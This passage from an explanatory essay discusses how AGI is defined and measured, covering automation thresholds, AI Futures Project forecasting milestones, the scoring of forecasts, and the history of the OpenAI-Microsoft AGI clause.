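Todd defends the human level for a different reason. An AI with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes people more productive. An AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce, and it could also do the research needed to build better AI. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year after the arrival of electricity and computers, but this kind of AI might raise it.

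The last few tasks to be automated matter so much because any work left to people limits total output. Suppose every product requires some work that only people can do. If machines take over 90% of the work, the same number of people can produce at most ten times as much. At 99%, they can produce up to a hundred times as much. At 100%, the number of people no longer limits production, although energy, materials and factories still do. Full automation is therefore a real threshold, and it depends on whether production still needs human work rather than on a test designer's choice of weights.

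It is a threshold for the replacement reading, however, and a high total score wouldn't reach it. An economy could also change enormously before reaching it, since going from 90% to 99% is a tenfold increase. Todd recognises this and recommends talking about more precise abilities, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses an Automated Coder as the first milestone in its forecasts. This is an AI that can do all the coding of a leading AI project and so replace its software engineers. It is much easier to recognise than general intelligence, because people can check whether the project still needs its engineers. Coding is also economically important, since better coding speeds up the development of AI itself.

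Later waypoints are harder to measure. A Superintelligent AI Researcher must exceed the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one, so even this careful scheme uses a difference between people as its unit. If the median researcher produces one useful result a year and the best produces ten, the gap is nine and the AI has to produce 28. But researchers' results differ so much in importance that two judges could easily disagree about those numbers.

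### Research goal, forecast and contract

A vague research goal can still be useful. Goertzel and Legg didn't need to know exactly what would count as AGI to decide that programs should do more than play chess. But a laboratory with a vague goal may aim at whatever is easiest to measure, or copy human abilities when different ones would be more useful. Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the goal partly because of these risks. A laboratory can guard against them by setting narrower targets along the way, and most already do.

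A forecast needs more precision, because someone eventually has to decide whether it came true. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. AGI has already arrived by Huang's standard but not by the Marcus-Brundage list, so nobody can score that forecast without first agreeing on a definition. Todd could score his own because he had written down tests, dates and amounts of money. An average of many people's AGI forecasts is even harder to interpret, since it may combine predictions of different events.

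The yardstick has worked worst in contracts, where the two sides may gain from reading it in opposite ways. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology under the "AGI clause" if OpenAI built a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft tried to fix the clause. According to Scientific American, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights would extend through 2032 and include models built after AGI. The panel might have prevented OpenAI from deciding alone, but it would still have had to choose which work counted, which people to compare the system with and how reliable the system had to be.

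Six months later the companies dropped the clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. These terms depend on fixed dates and a payment cap instead of a judgement about intelligence. In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported that the companies had revised the partnership again, with Microsoft giving up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

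Brockman's remark in September had no effect on Microsoft's licence under the April terms, but it could have started a legal fight over billions of dollars under the old clause.
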